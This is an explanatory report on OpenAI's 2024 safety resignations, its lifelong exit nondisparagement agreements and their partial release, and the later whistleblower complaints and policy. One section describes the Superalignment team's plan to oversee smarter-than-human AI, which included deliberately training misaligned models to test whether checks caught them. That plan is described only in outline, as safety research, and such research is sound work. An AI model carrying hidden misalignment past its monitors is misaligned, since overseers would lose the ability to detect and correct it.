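# OpenAI's 2024 accountability measures after its safety-staff departures

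## Who left OpenAI in 2024, and what did they say was wrong?

OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, lost the two heads of its long-term safety research in May 2024, when Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned. Within days, the press revealed that OpenAI had been making departing staff sign agreements not to criticise it. Over the next four months, the company released most former staff from those terms, created a Safety and Security Committee of its board, promised the US AI Safety Institute (a government body for testing advanced AI) early access to its next model, and then turned the committee into an independent oversight body. The timing suggests that these measures were a response to the resignations, but judging that also requires knowing who left, when, and why. Those who left did not all have the same complaint, and some voiced none.

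### A nonprofit board over a profit-making company

In 2024, OpenAI had an unusual structure, which the law professor Salib described in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* (2024). A nonprofit wholly controlled the for-profit company that built and sold the products. Most members of the nonprofit's board held no financial stake in that company. The board's first duty was to ensure safe "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, meaning machines at least as smart as people), ahead of shareholder value. The board could hire and fire the chief executive. It could also declare that OpenAI had attained AGI, at which point outside partners would lose any further right to use its technology. Microsoft had the most to lose, having invested $13 billion according to Fortune (2024).

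This gave a handful of people without shares a great deal of formal power over a very valuable business, but they could use it only if management told them what was going on. Natasha McCauley, who joined the board in 2018, described that problem in a video deposition: "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Jurors watched the deposition in May 2026, during the trial of a lawsuit by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who accuses the company of abandoning its charitable purpose.

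The board acted on those doubts on 17 November 2023, when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors (Fortune, 2023). Sutskever, the chief scientist, was one of the directors behind the dismissal. He testified in 2026 that he had spent months gathering evidence beforehand, according to *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026). Greg Brockman, the company's president, quit in protest, and most of the staff threatened to leave unless Altman returned. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) pointed out that the company's commercial prospects had made the staff's equity worth millions. Altman was back within five days. McCauley and most of the old board left. Sutskever also lost his seat, though by then he said he regretted his part in the dismissal.

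### What the review found, and what the new board changed

The new board hired a law firm, WilmerHale, to investigate. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the old board removed Altman because trust between them had broken down. WilmerHale found that the board had acted within its discretion, but too fast and without a full inquiry, and that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the decision was not based on concerns about product safety or security, or the pace of development.

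That last finding matters because many outsiders saw the dismissal as a fight over safety. Salib wrote that the board had doubted whether Altman would candidly share safety-relevant information. Testimony from 2026 gives his reading some support. In a deposition described in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), Mira Murati, chief technology officer at the time of the dismissal, testified that Altman had once wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal board that reviewed models before release. McCauley listed resistance to oversight and lying among the old board's concerns, and said that the stakes for AI safety were about to rise.

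The two accounts are more compatible than they seem. A board can dismiss an executive because it does not believe him, without any particular product in mind, and still care about honesty mainly because its job is safety. WilmerHale's finding concerns the board's motive in November 2023 and does not establish whether OpenAI's safety work was sound.

On 8 March 2024 OpenAI announced the resulting changes to its board and governance. Altman rejoined the board, along with three new directors: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, head of the grocery-delivery company Instacart. OpenAI (2024) stressed the new directors' experience in leading global organisations and dealing with regulators. The board also adopted new governance guidelines, tightened its conflict-of-interest policy, added committees (including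 one for "Mission & Strategy") and set up a whistleblower hotline that employees and contractors could use anonymously. These changes came two months before the resignations that people usually treat as the start of the story.

### The Superalignment team

Sutskever and Leike led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which was launched on 5 July 2023 to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than the people supervising them. Developers usually make a chatbot behave by having people rate its answers and training it towards the ones they prefer. That stops working once the raters can no longer tell a good answer from a bad one, and OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) conceded that nobody had a solution. The team gave itself four years to find one.

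The plan was to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a human researcher, then run it on a vast amount of computing power to do most of the remaining work. This required using AI systems to help people judge the output of other AI systems, automating the search for bad behaviour and for signs of problems inside a model, and deliberately training misaligned models to see whether the tests caught them. OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, but half a dozen people told Fortune (2024) that it never kept that promise.

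The team had about 20 people, by Leike's estimate in late 2023, and was the only one at OpenAI devoted entirely to a problem that the company had described as a possible cause of human extinction. Other staff worked on the safety of current products such as ChatGPT, so OpenAI still had people doing safety work after the team closed.

### The departures before May

The first exits of 2024 attracted little attention. William Saunders, a member of the Superalignment team, resigned on 15 February and answered "no comment" when people asked him why. On 11 April OpenAI fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking confidential information. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance, had quit by 18 April. He said he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of AGI, and he refused to sign the exit agreement. Cullen O'Keefe,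 who worked on policy and law, left to direct research at the Institute for Law & AI and made no public complaint.

These dates come from a roster that the newsletter writer thezvi compiled in *OpenAI* a few days after Sutskever and Leike resigned. He counted seven safety researchers who had left in six months and compared that number with the size of the Superalignment team, about 20 people. The seven were Sutskever, Leike, Ryan Lowe and the five researchers above except O'Keefe.

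The comparison overstates the loss to that team. OpenAI dismissed two of the seven, and Kokotajlo worked on governance. Of the seven, only Kokotajlo and Leike had by then said publicly that they left because of how OpenAI handled safety.

The others' silence is hard to interpret, because they may have had no grievance or may have signed a promise not to criticise OpenAI. The journalist Sigal Samuel reported in Vox that May that, according to unnamed insiders, safety-minded employees had gradually stopped believing Altman. That would connect the departures to the old board's complaint, but nobody outside Vox can check the sources.

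### Sutskever, Leike and Krueger

Sutskever and Leike announced their resignations on 14 May, the day after OpenAI released a new model, GPT-4o. Sutskever raised no objections in his message. He called the company's trajectory "nothing short of miraculous", said he was confident it would build safe and beneficial AGI, and mentioned a new project that meant a lot to him personally. Leike at first wrote only "I resigned."

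Three days later Leike explained his departure on X. He had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its core priorities for quite some time, until they reached a breaking point. His team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power for its research. In the best-known line, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He wanted far more effort to go into preparing for the next generations of models, and he listed neglected subjects ranging from security and monitoring to the effects of AI on society, well beyond his own team's remit. He did not mention Altman, the exit agreements or the board. He asked the remaining staff to change the culture from within.

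The same day, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had dissolved the Superalignment team and would fold its work into wider research efforts (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*).

Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, wrote in a series of posts on 22 May that she had given notice on 14 May, a few hours before she heard that Sutskever and Leike were leaving, and had decided independently of them. She shared their concerns and also raised concerns about how OpenAI made decisions, how it documented and enforced its policies, how transparent and accountable it was, and how its technology affected inequality, rights and the environment. Of all the public statements that spring, hers came closest to asking for accountability itself, while Leike asked for computing power and attention.

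Salib concluded from the exits that OpenAI had abandoned its support for safety work. He argued that worried researchers would leave only if this had happened, because OpenAI was arguably the best place in the world for them. It had the best models to study and plenty of money, and anyone inside would be well placed to raise the alarm. He considered whether the team had simply become obsolete, but rejected this explanation because Sutskever and Leike could easily have moved to well-paid work on making models more capable.

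This argument is persuasive about Leike, who said much the same himself, but weaker for the group as a whole. Salib counts O'Keefe among those who raised the alarm, although O'Keefe had not. Worried researchers could also work elsewhere. Before the end of May, Leike had joined Anthropic, a rival developer of advanced models, to continue the same kind of research.

In June, Kokotajlo told the New York Times that OpenAI was "recklessly racing" to build AGI first. Platformer complained that he offered little evidence. His only specific example in the article was a claim that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer acknowledged that confidentiality agreements might explain the lack of detail.

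### The reply from Altman and Brockman

Altman first agreed with Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do and wrote that the company was committed to doing it. He and Brockman then published a longer joint statement, in which they wrote that OpenAI had raised awareness of the risks of AGI, put great effort into releasing GPT-4 safely, and adopted a Preparedness Framework, its policy for rating a model's dangerous capabilities and deciding on safeguards. They expected future systems to act on users' behalf and said these systems would need much more foundational safety work. They did not know when they would reach their "safety bar for releases", and they accepted that this might delay products.

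The sentence about delays is the closest the statement comes to a commitment. Altman and Brockman did not answer Leike on computing power or explain why the Superalignment team had closed. They also did not announce a committee, outside testing or any other new check on the company. thezvi complained that he could find nothing new in the statement, which is a little harsh but mostly right. The measures that followed, whether or not the resignations led to them, came after this first reply.

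### Those who left later in the year

Senior people kept leaving after the summer. Their public announcements gave these reasons:

| Who | Announced (2024) | Reason given at the time |
|---|---|---|
| John Schulman, co-founder and alignment researcher | 5 August | To focus on alignment and hands-on research at Anthropic; he said OpenAI's leaders had supported alignment work |
| Mira Murati, chief technology officer | 25 September | To make time for exploration of her own |
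| Miles Brundage, senior adviser for AGI Readiness | 23 October | To publish more freely and work on AI policy from outside the industry |
| Lilian Weng, vice-president for research and safety | 8 November | To try something new after almost seven years |
| Rosie Campbell, policy researcher on AGI Readiness | 30 November | Unease at changes over the past year, and the loss of Brundage and her team |

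These departures can't have caused the first measures, because OpenAI had already released most former staff from non-disparagement agreements and formed the committee before Schulman, the first of the five, left. He left before the committee became independent in September. The other four left after that, so their departures are evidence of conditions at OpenAI after the measures were in place.

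The reasons the five gave do not show that they all left in protest over safety. Schulman made a point of denying that he had. Murati later testified that Altman said opposite things to different people and was "creating chaos" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026), but she did not give that as her reason for leaving, and in 2023 she had wanted him to stay as chief executive. Brundage did warn that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready for AGI.

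### Campbell's testimony

Campbell is the one member of this later group whose reasons a court has examined. Musk's lawyers called her as a witness on 7 May 2026. She said that the mission of benefiting humanity had drawn her to OpenAI, and that during her years there she watched the company become less focused on research and more focused on commercial products. After Altman's reinstatement she worried that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced. Late in 2024 she learned that OpenAI was going to dissolve the AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of AGI and how to reduce them. The company let its members look for other jobs inside OpenAI. Campbell found none that would let her do the work she cared about, so she left. (The Mendocino Voice's report of her testimony also places the end of the Superalignment team in late 2024, which conflicts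 with the Bloomberg report of May that year.)

She was not a neutral witness. A year earlier, she was among twelve former employees who asked to file a brief in the same case (Fortune, 2025). Still, her testimony fits what she wrote when she left, long before the trial.

On cross-examination, OpenAI's lawyers asked Campbell whether she understood that developing AI took massive amounts of computing power, the kind OpenAI got through its deals with Microsoft. Campbell conceded that commercial AI products needed it, but said that it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". Her former colleagues on the Superalignment team would have had trouble agreeing with her about the mission. Their plan depended on vast amounts of computing power, and a shortage of it was one of Leike's complaints when he resigned.

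## What did the exit agreements forbid, and how were former staff released?

To keep the equity they had already earned, employees leaving OpenAI had to sign an agreement that barred them for life from criticising the company or revealing what they had signed. This may partly explain why several of the researchers who left in early 2024 gave no public reason for going. Vox reported the terms on 17 May 2024. Six days later, OpenAI wrote to its former staff and released most of them from the promise not to criticise it.

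### What staff had earned

OpenAI paid its staff partly in "profit participation units", which gave the holder a share of the company's profits up to a limit, according to National Law Review's *Musk v. Altman and the New Economics of AI Executive Compensation* (2026). Units "vest" over time, so an employee who stays long enough earns the right to keep them. Equity often made up most of employees' expected earnings, Vox reported, and people in the industry think of vested equity as their property, like salary already in the bank.

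OpenAI had no publicly traded shares, so holders who wanted to turn their units into cash had to wait for a "tender offer", in which the company lets current and former staff sell. Former staff therefore needed OpenAI's cooperation both to keep their units and to sell them.

### What a leaver had to sign

One set of exit papers from OpenAI (2024) is public, without the employee's name. It consists of a separation letter and a contract called a "General Release". In the letter, OpenAI confirmed the resignation and pointed to a condition in the agreements granting the employee's units. Under that condition, anyone with vested units had to sign a "release of claims agreement" within 60 days to keep them.

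The General Release included a very broad waiver of the right to sue, covering claims from unpaid bonuses to retaliation and whistleblowing. It also included promises that had nothing to do with lawsuits. Someone who noticed the 60-day condition when joining OpenAI could reasonably have expected only a waiver, since departing employees commonly give up the right to sue in a release of claims.

In paragraph 14, the nondisparagement clause, the employee agreed not to make "any disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" to any third party in a way "reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". Defamation law already covers false statements, so the clause mainly added a ban on "disparaging" and "derogatory" ones, which can be accurate. It had no exception for true statements and no end date. It protected OpenAI's officers, directors, employees and investors as well as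 the company.

Under paragraph 10, the employee had to keep the agreement's terms secret "now and forever", so someone who had signed could not publicly explain their silence. They could tell their lawyer, accountant, tax adviser and immediate family the terms, but were liable if any of those people disclosed them.

Under Paragraph 11, an employee who broke these promises would owe OpenAI damages with no upper limit, and OpenAI could also recover the equity and its legal costs. Disputes would go to a private arbitrator rather than a judge or jury.

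The agreements still let employees obey court orders, exercise their rights under US labour law to act together with other workers, and give information to government agencies. But employees waived any money they might receive from an agency's case. Whistleblowers later took the agreements to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets.

OpenAI gave very little in return. The stated benefit was that employees would keep their vested units, which they had already earned. OpenAI did not promise to refrain from criticising them. The lack of a mutual promise mattered later because OpenAI's release of former staff excluded people whose clauses bound both parties.

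### Seven days to decide

The letter gave departing employees 60 days to sign, but in two cases that Vox reviewed, the exit documents expired after seven days. When one employee asked for another week to review them, a representative replied that the release "requires your signature within 7 days". Another asked for two more weeks, and OpenAI warned that refusing to sign "could impact your equity" and added that it was "just doing things by the book".

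Vox asked four experts in employment and labour law whether this was normal, and one of them, the California lawyer Chambord Benton-Hayes, called a threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual". A week is also a short time to find a lawyer. The General Release ran to 20 paragraphs and required employees to confirm that they had either used a lawyer or chosen not to.

Vox reported that most former employees gave in and signed. One man declined to sign the first agreement and sought legal advice. OpenAI then stopped telling him that it could cancel his units, but it told him in later documents that without a signature he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender offers". He would still own the units but have no way to sell them.

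OpenAI's power to do this came from the founding documents of the holding company that handled staff equity. Besides the 60-day rule, Vox found clauses that let OpenAI, at its own discretion, reduce the vested units of anyone it dismissed to zero and decide who could take part in a tender offer. Vox dated these documents to 10 April 2023. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023) has the same date and opens with a notice that the company's duty to its mission comes before any obligation to make a profit. A person close to OpenAI complained to Vox that documents meant to put safe AGI first had instead created "multiple ways to retaliate" against critics.

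Vox asked whether OpenAI had barred former employees from sales or planned to. A spokesperson answered that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work", and that the company did not expect this to change. This would reassure someone who had joined a competitor, but it was less helpful to someone who had refused to sign an exit agreement, since the spokesperson did not mention signatures.

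### What refusing could cost

Suppose an employee left in spring 2024 with vested units worth $1 million. (The figure is only an illustration; Vox wrote of sums in the millions.) They had three possible outcomes:

- **Sign.** The employee keeps units worth $1 million and can hope to sell them at the next tender offer. If they publish a critical article two years later, OpenAI can demand the units back, along with damages and legal costs, so speaking out could cost them more than $1 million.
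- **Refuse, and lose the units.** After 60 days OpenAI can cancel the units. The employee is free to criticise the company but has paid $1 million for that freedom.
- **Refuse, and keep units that they cannot sell.** The employee still has $1 million on paper, and no cash until OpenAI changes its mind or goes public.

The amount staff risked by refusing to sign also rose with the company's value. A staff share sale in February 2024 valued OpenAI at $86 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). A sale in October 2025 valued it at about $500 billion. If the units had kept pace, the $1 million holding would have grown to about $5.8 million, though dilution from new investment would have made the real figure lower. About 600 current and former employees sold $6.6 billion of equity in the October sale, an average of $11 million each,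 according to CzechCrunch's *Včera ajťáci, dnes mají miliony dolarů na účtech*, a Czech article based on Wall Street Journal reporting. Former staff could evidently still sell in 2025, but these totals do not show whether OpenAI had turned anyone away.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left by 18 April, is the best-known person to have refused to sign. Piper (2024) reported in Vox's *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* that he publicly confirmed he had to give up what would probably have been a huge sum to leave without signing, but she gave no dollar figure. Engadget's *OpenAI scraps controversial nondisparagement agreement with employees* mentions an unnamed former employee who put the loss from refusing at several times their family's net worth.

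Whether Kokotajlo actually lost his units is less certain. OpenAI has always maintained that it never cancelled anyone's vested equity, and the dates allow both accounts to be true. Unless he left before 18 March, his 60 days had not run out when Vox published its first article. He could therefore have sincerely believed he had given up his equity when OpenAI had not yet had reason to cancel it. He made his decision on that belief, so it took as much courage whether or not he lost the units.

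### From the first report to the memo

Piper's article of Friday 17 May described the lifelong ban, the secrecy and the threat to equity. OpenAI did not comment in time for publication, but a spokesperson later told her that the company had never cancelled a current or former employee's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Her sources said they understood this to be a change of policy. When she asked whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

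Altman responded on X the next day. He repeated that OpenAI had never taken back vested equity, but admitted that its exit documents had contained a provision about "potential equity cancellation" and said it should never have been there. He called this "one of the few times i've been genuinely embarrassed running openai" and wrote "i did not know this was happening and i should have". He added that OpenAI was already fixing the paperwork and that former employees worried about an old agreement could contact him.

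This addressed the threat to equity but did not release anyone from the promise not to criticise. Former employees would also have had to take the next step themselves, by approaching the chief executive of the company they were afraid of.

On 22 May, Vox published a second report based on hundreds of pages of leaked documents. Bloomberg reported that Altman, chief strategy officer Jason Kwon and chief operating officer Brad Lightcap answered questions about the agreements at a regular staff meeting the same day. By that evening, OpenAI had sent Vox a much fuller statement. It said it was removing nondisparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and releasing former employees from existing ones "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". It also said it was "incredibly sorry" to be changing the language only now.

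OpenAI sent the memo to former staff on Thursday 23 May, five days after Altman's apology. In that time it had gone from inviting individual enquiries to contacting people itself. Staff and the press were both questioning the executives that week, so the timing alone does not show which of them prompted the change.

### What the executives had signed

The leaked documents made Altman's apology harder to accept. Kwon and Diane Yoon, then vice-president of people, had signed the separation letter with the 60-day condition. Lightcap had signed the secret agreement. Altman had signed the last page of the holding company's founding documents three times.

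Gizmodo took the documents to suggest that Altman did know. His signatures do not quite prove it, because chief executives do not always read every clause of the long agreements that lawyers draft for them. He may also have meant that he was unaware of the threats to departing staff, rather than of the powers that made those threats possible. Still, he had formally approved those powers 13 months before he apologised. Vox asked OpenAI how such clauses could have got into the documents without his knowledge, and the company did not answer directly.

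Kwon's position was more awkward because he had signed a letter that stated the threat in one plain sentence. In a message to employees, he acknowledged that the provision had existed since 2019 and said the team had caught it about a month earlier, adding that "the fact that it went this long before the catch is on me". That puts the discovery around April. That spring, OpenAI also sent at least one of the emails in which it insisted on a seven-day deadline, but it is unclear whether this was before or after the discovery.

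OpenAI's main defence, that it never cancelled any vested equity, may well be true. Vox did not report a case in which the company had done so. But the threat could work without being carried out, because the company had no reason to cancel the equity of someone who signed to protect it. Vox similarly pointed out that OpenAI could stop someone from selling their equity in a tender offer and still truthfully claim that it had not taken the equity away.

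### What the memo changed

In the memo, OpenAI wrote that each former employee might have heard on leaving that they had to sign a general release to keep their vested units. It said it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not the person had signed. According to CNBC, which saw the memo, OpenAI also promised not to enforce nondisparagement terms or non-solicitation terms, which bar people from luring away a company's staff or customers.

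| Term | Position before May 2024 | Position after the memo |
|---|---|---|
| Vested units | OpenAI could cancel them if the leaver did not sign within 60 days | OpenAI promised not to cancel them, whether or not the person had signed |
| One-sided nondisparagement clause | Lifelong | OpenAI released former staff and dropped the clause from its standard papers |
| Mutual nondisparagement clause | Each side had to refrain from criticising the other | Still in force |
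| Non-solicitation terms | In force | OpenAI would not enforce them |
| Secrecy about the agreement itself | Lifelong | Unclear, because the emails to former staff differed |
| Confidentiality of company information | In force | Still in force |
| Access to tender offers | At OpenAI's discretion | No commitment |

Former employees compared the emails in the comments on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, and found that the wording differed. In one version, OpenAI wrote that it did "not intend to enforce the Agreement", which seems to cover the secrecy clause too. In another, it released the person only from "any non-disparagement and non-solicitation provision".

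One former employee, who had worked at OpenAI in 2017, wanted to announce that the company had released him, but realised he was still obliged not to admit that there had been anything to release him from. He asked the human resources department for permission and got it. Others may have kept quiet for the same reason, though he acknowledged that he might have been unusually cautious.

Some former staff also wondered whether an email could change the contract. The General Release required both parties to sign any amendment, and OpenAI had sent its notice without asking for signatures. However, the same paragraph of the release mentions waivers separately and does not require both signatures for them, so the notice may be valid as a waiver. OpenAI would in any case find it difficult to sue someone for criticism after telling them in writing that they were free to make it. A former employee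 who had since worked with METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had received legal advice that the whole agreement was probably unenforceable from the start.

The lack of a guarantee about tender offers mattered more in practice. Vox called the new statement a huge step forward, but urged OpenAI to promise not to exclude anyone from a sale for refusing to sign or for criticising the company. Without that promise, former employees who still held units had a reason to be careful about what they said, even with the nondisparagement clause gone.

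### The people with mutual clauses

OpenAI kept the non-disparagement clause in force where it bound both sides. The standard contract bound only the employee, so this exception applied to people who had negotiated different terms, who were likely to be senior. Kelsey Piper wrote in the LessWrong discussion that they included Ilya Sutskever and probably the former OpenAI staff who went on to lead Anthropic. Jacob Hilton, a former employee whom OpenAI had released, guessed that the exception covered the group that left for Anthropic and perhaps a few other senior people.

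A mutual clause is fairer than a one-sided one because the employee gets some protection in exchange for silence. But it isn't obvious that OpenAI needed to keep it, since the company could have released the employee and remained bound itself. The exception covered few people, but they included some of those who knew the most about how OpenAI's leaders made decisions. If Piper is right about Sutskever, his warm farewell message in May 2024 is weak evidence of what he thought. The standard clause made an exception for court orders, and if his did too, it would not have prevented his 2026 testimony about Altman.

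### How many people OpenAI released

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) put the number at "a majority" of past employees. OpenAI gave no count, and the LessWrong post was an attempt to find one. It gave an incomplete list of former staff and estimated that more than 500 people may have signed the agreements. Only five had publicly reported a release. The post said OpenAI had probably not emailed everyone, and it raised particular concern about people who now worked on AI policy or on testing AI models. It named Paul Christiano, head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute, as one of them, but did not establish that he had signed anything.

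They proposed a remedy based on the "warrant canary", a notice in which an internet company states that it has never received a secret government demand for its users' data. If the notice disappears, readers can infer that the company may have received one. Similarly, former OpenAI staff who were free to speak would say so publicly, and the silence of the rest would be stronger evidence that they were not free to speak.

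The estimate of 500 people who might have signed included some who hadn't. Three people the writers had originally singled out replied that they had never signed, and the writers removed them. Gretchen Krueger and Cullen O'Keefe were not subject to the agreement either, so a nondisparagement clause cannot explain O'Keefe's quiet exit.

Hilton said there were few announcements because some people were taking their time over what to say, others did not want to attach their names to a controversy, and most did not want to criticise their former employer anyway. He accepted that some legal ambiguity and some scope for retaliation remained.

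Piper then wrote in the discussion that she was "quite confident the contract has been widely retracted". About half a dozen former employees she had spoken to before the memo had all since told her that OpenAI had released them, and many others had confirmed the same. Apart from people with mutual clauses, she knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and had not received the email. People who had signed before 2019 did not reliably get one, but OpenAI released them if they asked. She thought that anyone left out would probably have contacted her anonymously. She also thought that a secret partial release would have been a foolish risk for a company already under heavy criticism.

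Her evidence is better than the low count of public statements. If OpenAI had released a random half of its former staff, the chance that six particular people would all be among them is 1 in 64. If it had released 90%, the chance is a little over one half, so six cases cannot distinguish a nearly complete release from a complete one. Her contacts were not a random sample, because they were willing to talk to a journalist about OpenAI. A company trying to keep its most likely critics quiet would have wanted to exclude such people from the release, if it knew who they were.

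The doubters were only partly persuaded. One replied that the concern was now mainly about a few key people, since anyone who judges OpenAI's models for a government should be able to show that they are free to criticise the company. Piper guessed that OpenAI had released anyone on the list of policy and testing staff who had signed. Hilton doubted that the clause influenced such people much, because officials already have good reasons not to disparage the companies they deal with, and some may never have noticed it in the contract.

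The former employee with the METR connection also thought that other pressures had mattered more than the nondisparagement clause. Labs can punish critics informally, such as by making life harder for their friends inside the company, and many researchers prefer to be seen as neutral experts. Most importantly, confidentiality agreements already prohibited criticism based on what a person had observed at work, so the clause added a restriction only on criticism based on public information. The General Release defined confidential information broadly enough to include OpenAI's policies, staffing and practices, and the memo did not change that definition.

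## How could staff raise safety concerns after the release?

After the memo of 23 May 2024, most former OpenAI staff were free to criticise the company but not to reveal what they had learned by working there. Current staff who thought a model was dangerous could tell a manager, use the anonymous hotline or go to a government agency, but they could not safely take their evidence to the public. OpenAI has since published and rewritten a policy on raising concerns, and California now protects some employees who report dangers that are not illegal.

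### What staff still could not say

The memo left the duty of confidentiality in place. Unlike the nondisparagement clause, that duty applies to private information whether or not it makes the company look bad.

William Saunders explained in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* that a confidentiality clause can cover anything about a company that is not public. That includes trade secrets, which a competitor could use to copy a system, but also internal discussions and safety measures that give nobody a commercial advantage. In his example, people at a company openly say at work that they don't care whether its AI systems make fair decisions. An employee could not repeat this outside the company, although it reveals nothing about how the technology works.

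The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed GPT-4o's safety testing into a week to meet a May launch date, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove its not silencing staff* (2024). A spokesperson replied that the company "didn't cut corners" but said the launch had been stressful. After the memo, a former employee who had worked on those tests could write that OpenAI released models too fast. But publishing the test schedule would still have broken the duty of confidentiality, and outsiders would need that kind of detail to judge whether the criticism was fair.

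Saunders was one of thirteen people, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, who signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* on 4 June 2024. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns" to anyone except the companies that might be ignoring them. They also thought ordinary whistleblower law was inadequate, because it protects people who report illegal acts, but many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously. Daniel Kokotajlo, who signed by name, had already put nearly $2 million in vested equity at risk by refusing the exit agreement, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*.

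### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

Other insiders turned to a regulator. On 1 July 2024, lawyers for one or more anonymous whistleblowers wrote to the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about a formal complaint they had filed against OpenAI. They relied on Rule 21F-17(a), which forbids companies to impede people from reporting possible breaches of securities law to the SEC. Their law firm listed the terms they objected to in Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024):

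- nondisparagement clauses with no exception for reports to the SEC
- a duty to get OpenAI's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities
- a duty to keep the agreements themselves secret
- a waiver of the rewards that Congress created for whistleblowers

The exit papers that later became public support the charges about secrecy and the waiver, but their exception for government agencies does not fit the charge about prior consent. The lawyers may have been referring to other contracts, since they also objected to agreements that staff signed to get their jobs, though the complaint is confidential.

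OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make "protected disclosures" (reports that employees cannot legally be punished for making), and that it had already removed nondisparagement terms from its departure process. The lawyers considered this insufficient and, Legal Dive reported, wanted the SEC to make OpenAI correct all its past agreements, even if the new ones complied. Past cases supported their position, because the SEC can find a violation without proof that the employer ever acted against anyone. OpenAI's defence that it had never cancelled anybody's equity would therefore not have helped.

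No outcome is publicly known, and the SEC told Legal Dive that it does not comment on whether a submission exists. In 2023 the SEC fined the investment firm D.E. Shaw $10 million for confidentiality terms with no exception for SEC whistleblowers. More recently the shoe retailer Foot Locker agreed to pay $148,000, which Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026) called a significant decrease from many earlier penalties. Even $10 million would have been a small sum for OpenAI. Notifying every past and current employee of their rights, as the whistleblowers requested, could have made more difference. But the rule concerns reports about securities law, which a dangerous model does not necessarily violate.

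Five senators led by Brian Schatz also raised the complaint in a letter to Altman on 22 July (Senator Schatz's office, 2024). They asked whether OpenAI would drop any other terms it could use to punish public critics, such as the power to exclude them from tender offers. They also asked whom its whistleblower channels reported to. They pointed out that OpenAI already required its suppliers to have such channels, and asked whether it followed the same practice itself.

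On 1 August, Grassley (2024), a Republican senator, asked OpenAI for the revised agreements and a record of every employee request to disclose information to federal authorities. His office said OpenAI had not yet provided documents his staff had requested in July. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had "voided non-disparagement provisions for all current and former employees back in May". This claim was broader than the memo, in which OpenAI had kept mutual non-disparagement clauses in force.

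### The policy of October 2024

In October 2024 OpenAI became the first frontier AI developer to publish its internal whistleblowing policy, according to *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies. When the Future of Life Institute surveyed developers a year later for *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), OpenAI could cite its public policy, while others said theirs were private.

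In its three-page Raising Concerns Policy, OpenAI (2024) told staff they could report concerns to a manager, human resources, the legal team or the Integrity Line, a hotline where they could stay anonymous. It promised not to retaliate against anyone who raised a concern in good faith, even if the concern turned out to be wrong. The policy also allowed staff to take information to the SEC or any other agency that enforces laws or regulations, but it did not extend that permission to the press or the public.

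OpenAI handled reports differently depending on their subject. "Dedicated functions" within the company investigated alleged misconduct, and certain categories went to the board's Audit Committee. Under "AI safety", the policy listed violations of laws, regulations or company policies. If someone objected to a business decision, including a product launch, OpenAI would refer the concern to "the appropriate teams" responsible for that subject. So if an employee thought a launch was reckless but could not identify a violation, the complaint might go to the people who had planned the launch.

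OpenAI's October policy fell short of what the company had implied in June. Its response to the open letter had cited both the hotline and the new Safety and Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). The October policy did not mention the committee, so staff had no stated route from the hotline to the directors responsible for safety.

The signatories of the open letter had asked AI companies to accept four principles. OpenAI's position in October 2024 compares with them as follows:

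| What the signatories asked for | OpenAI's position in October 2024 |
|---|---|
| No ban on risk-related criticism, and no retaliation through vested equity | Mostly accepted in May, except for mutual clauses; no guarantee of access to tender offers |
| A verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body | Partly accepted: an anonymous line for staff, but OpenAI chose what reached the board, and there was no independent body |
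| Freedom to raise concerns with the public too, as long as trade secrets stay protected | Not accepted: confidentiality covered much more than trade secrets |
| No retaliation for publishing confidential information about risks after other processes have failed | Not accepted |

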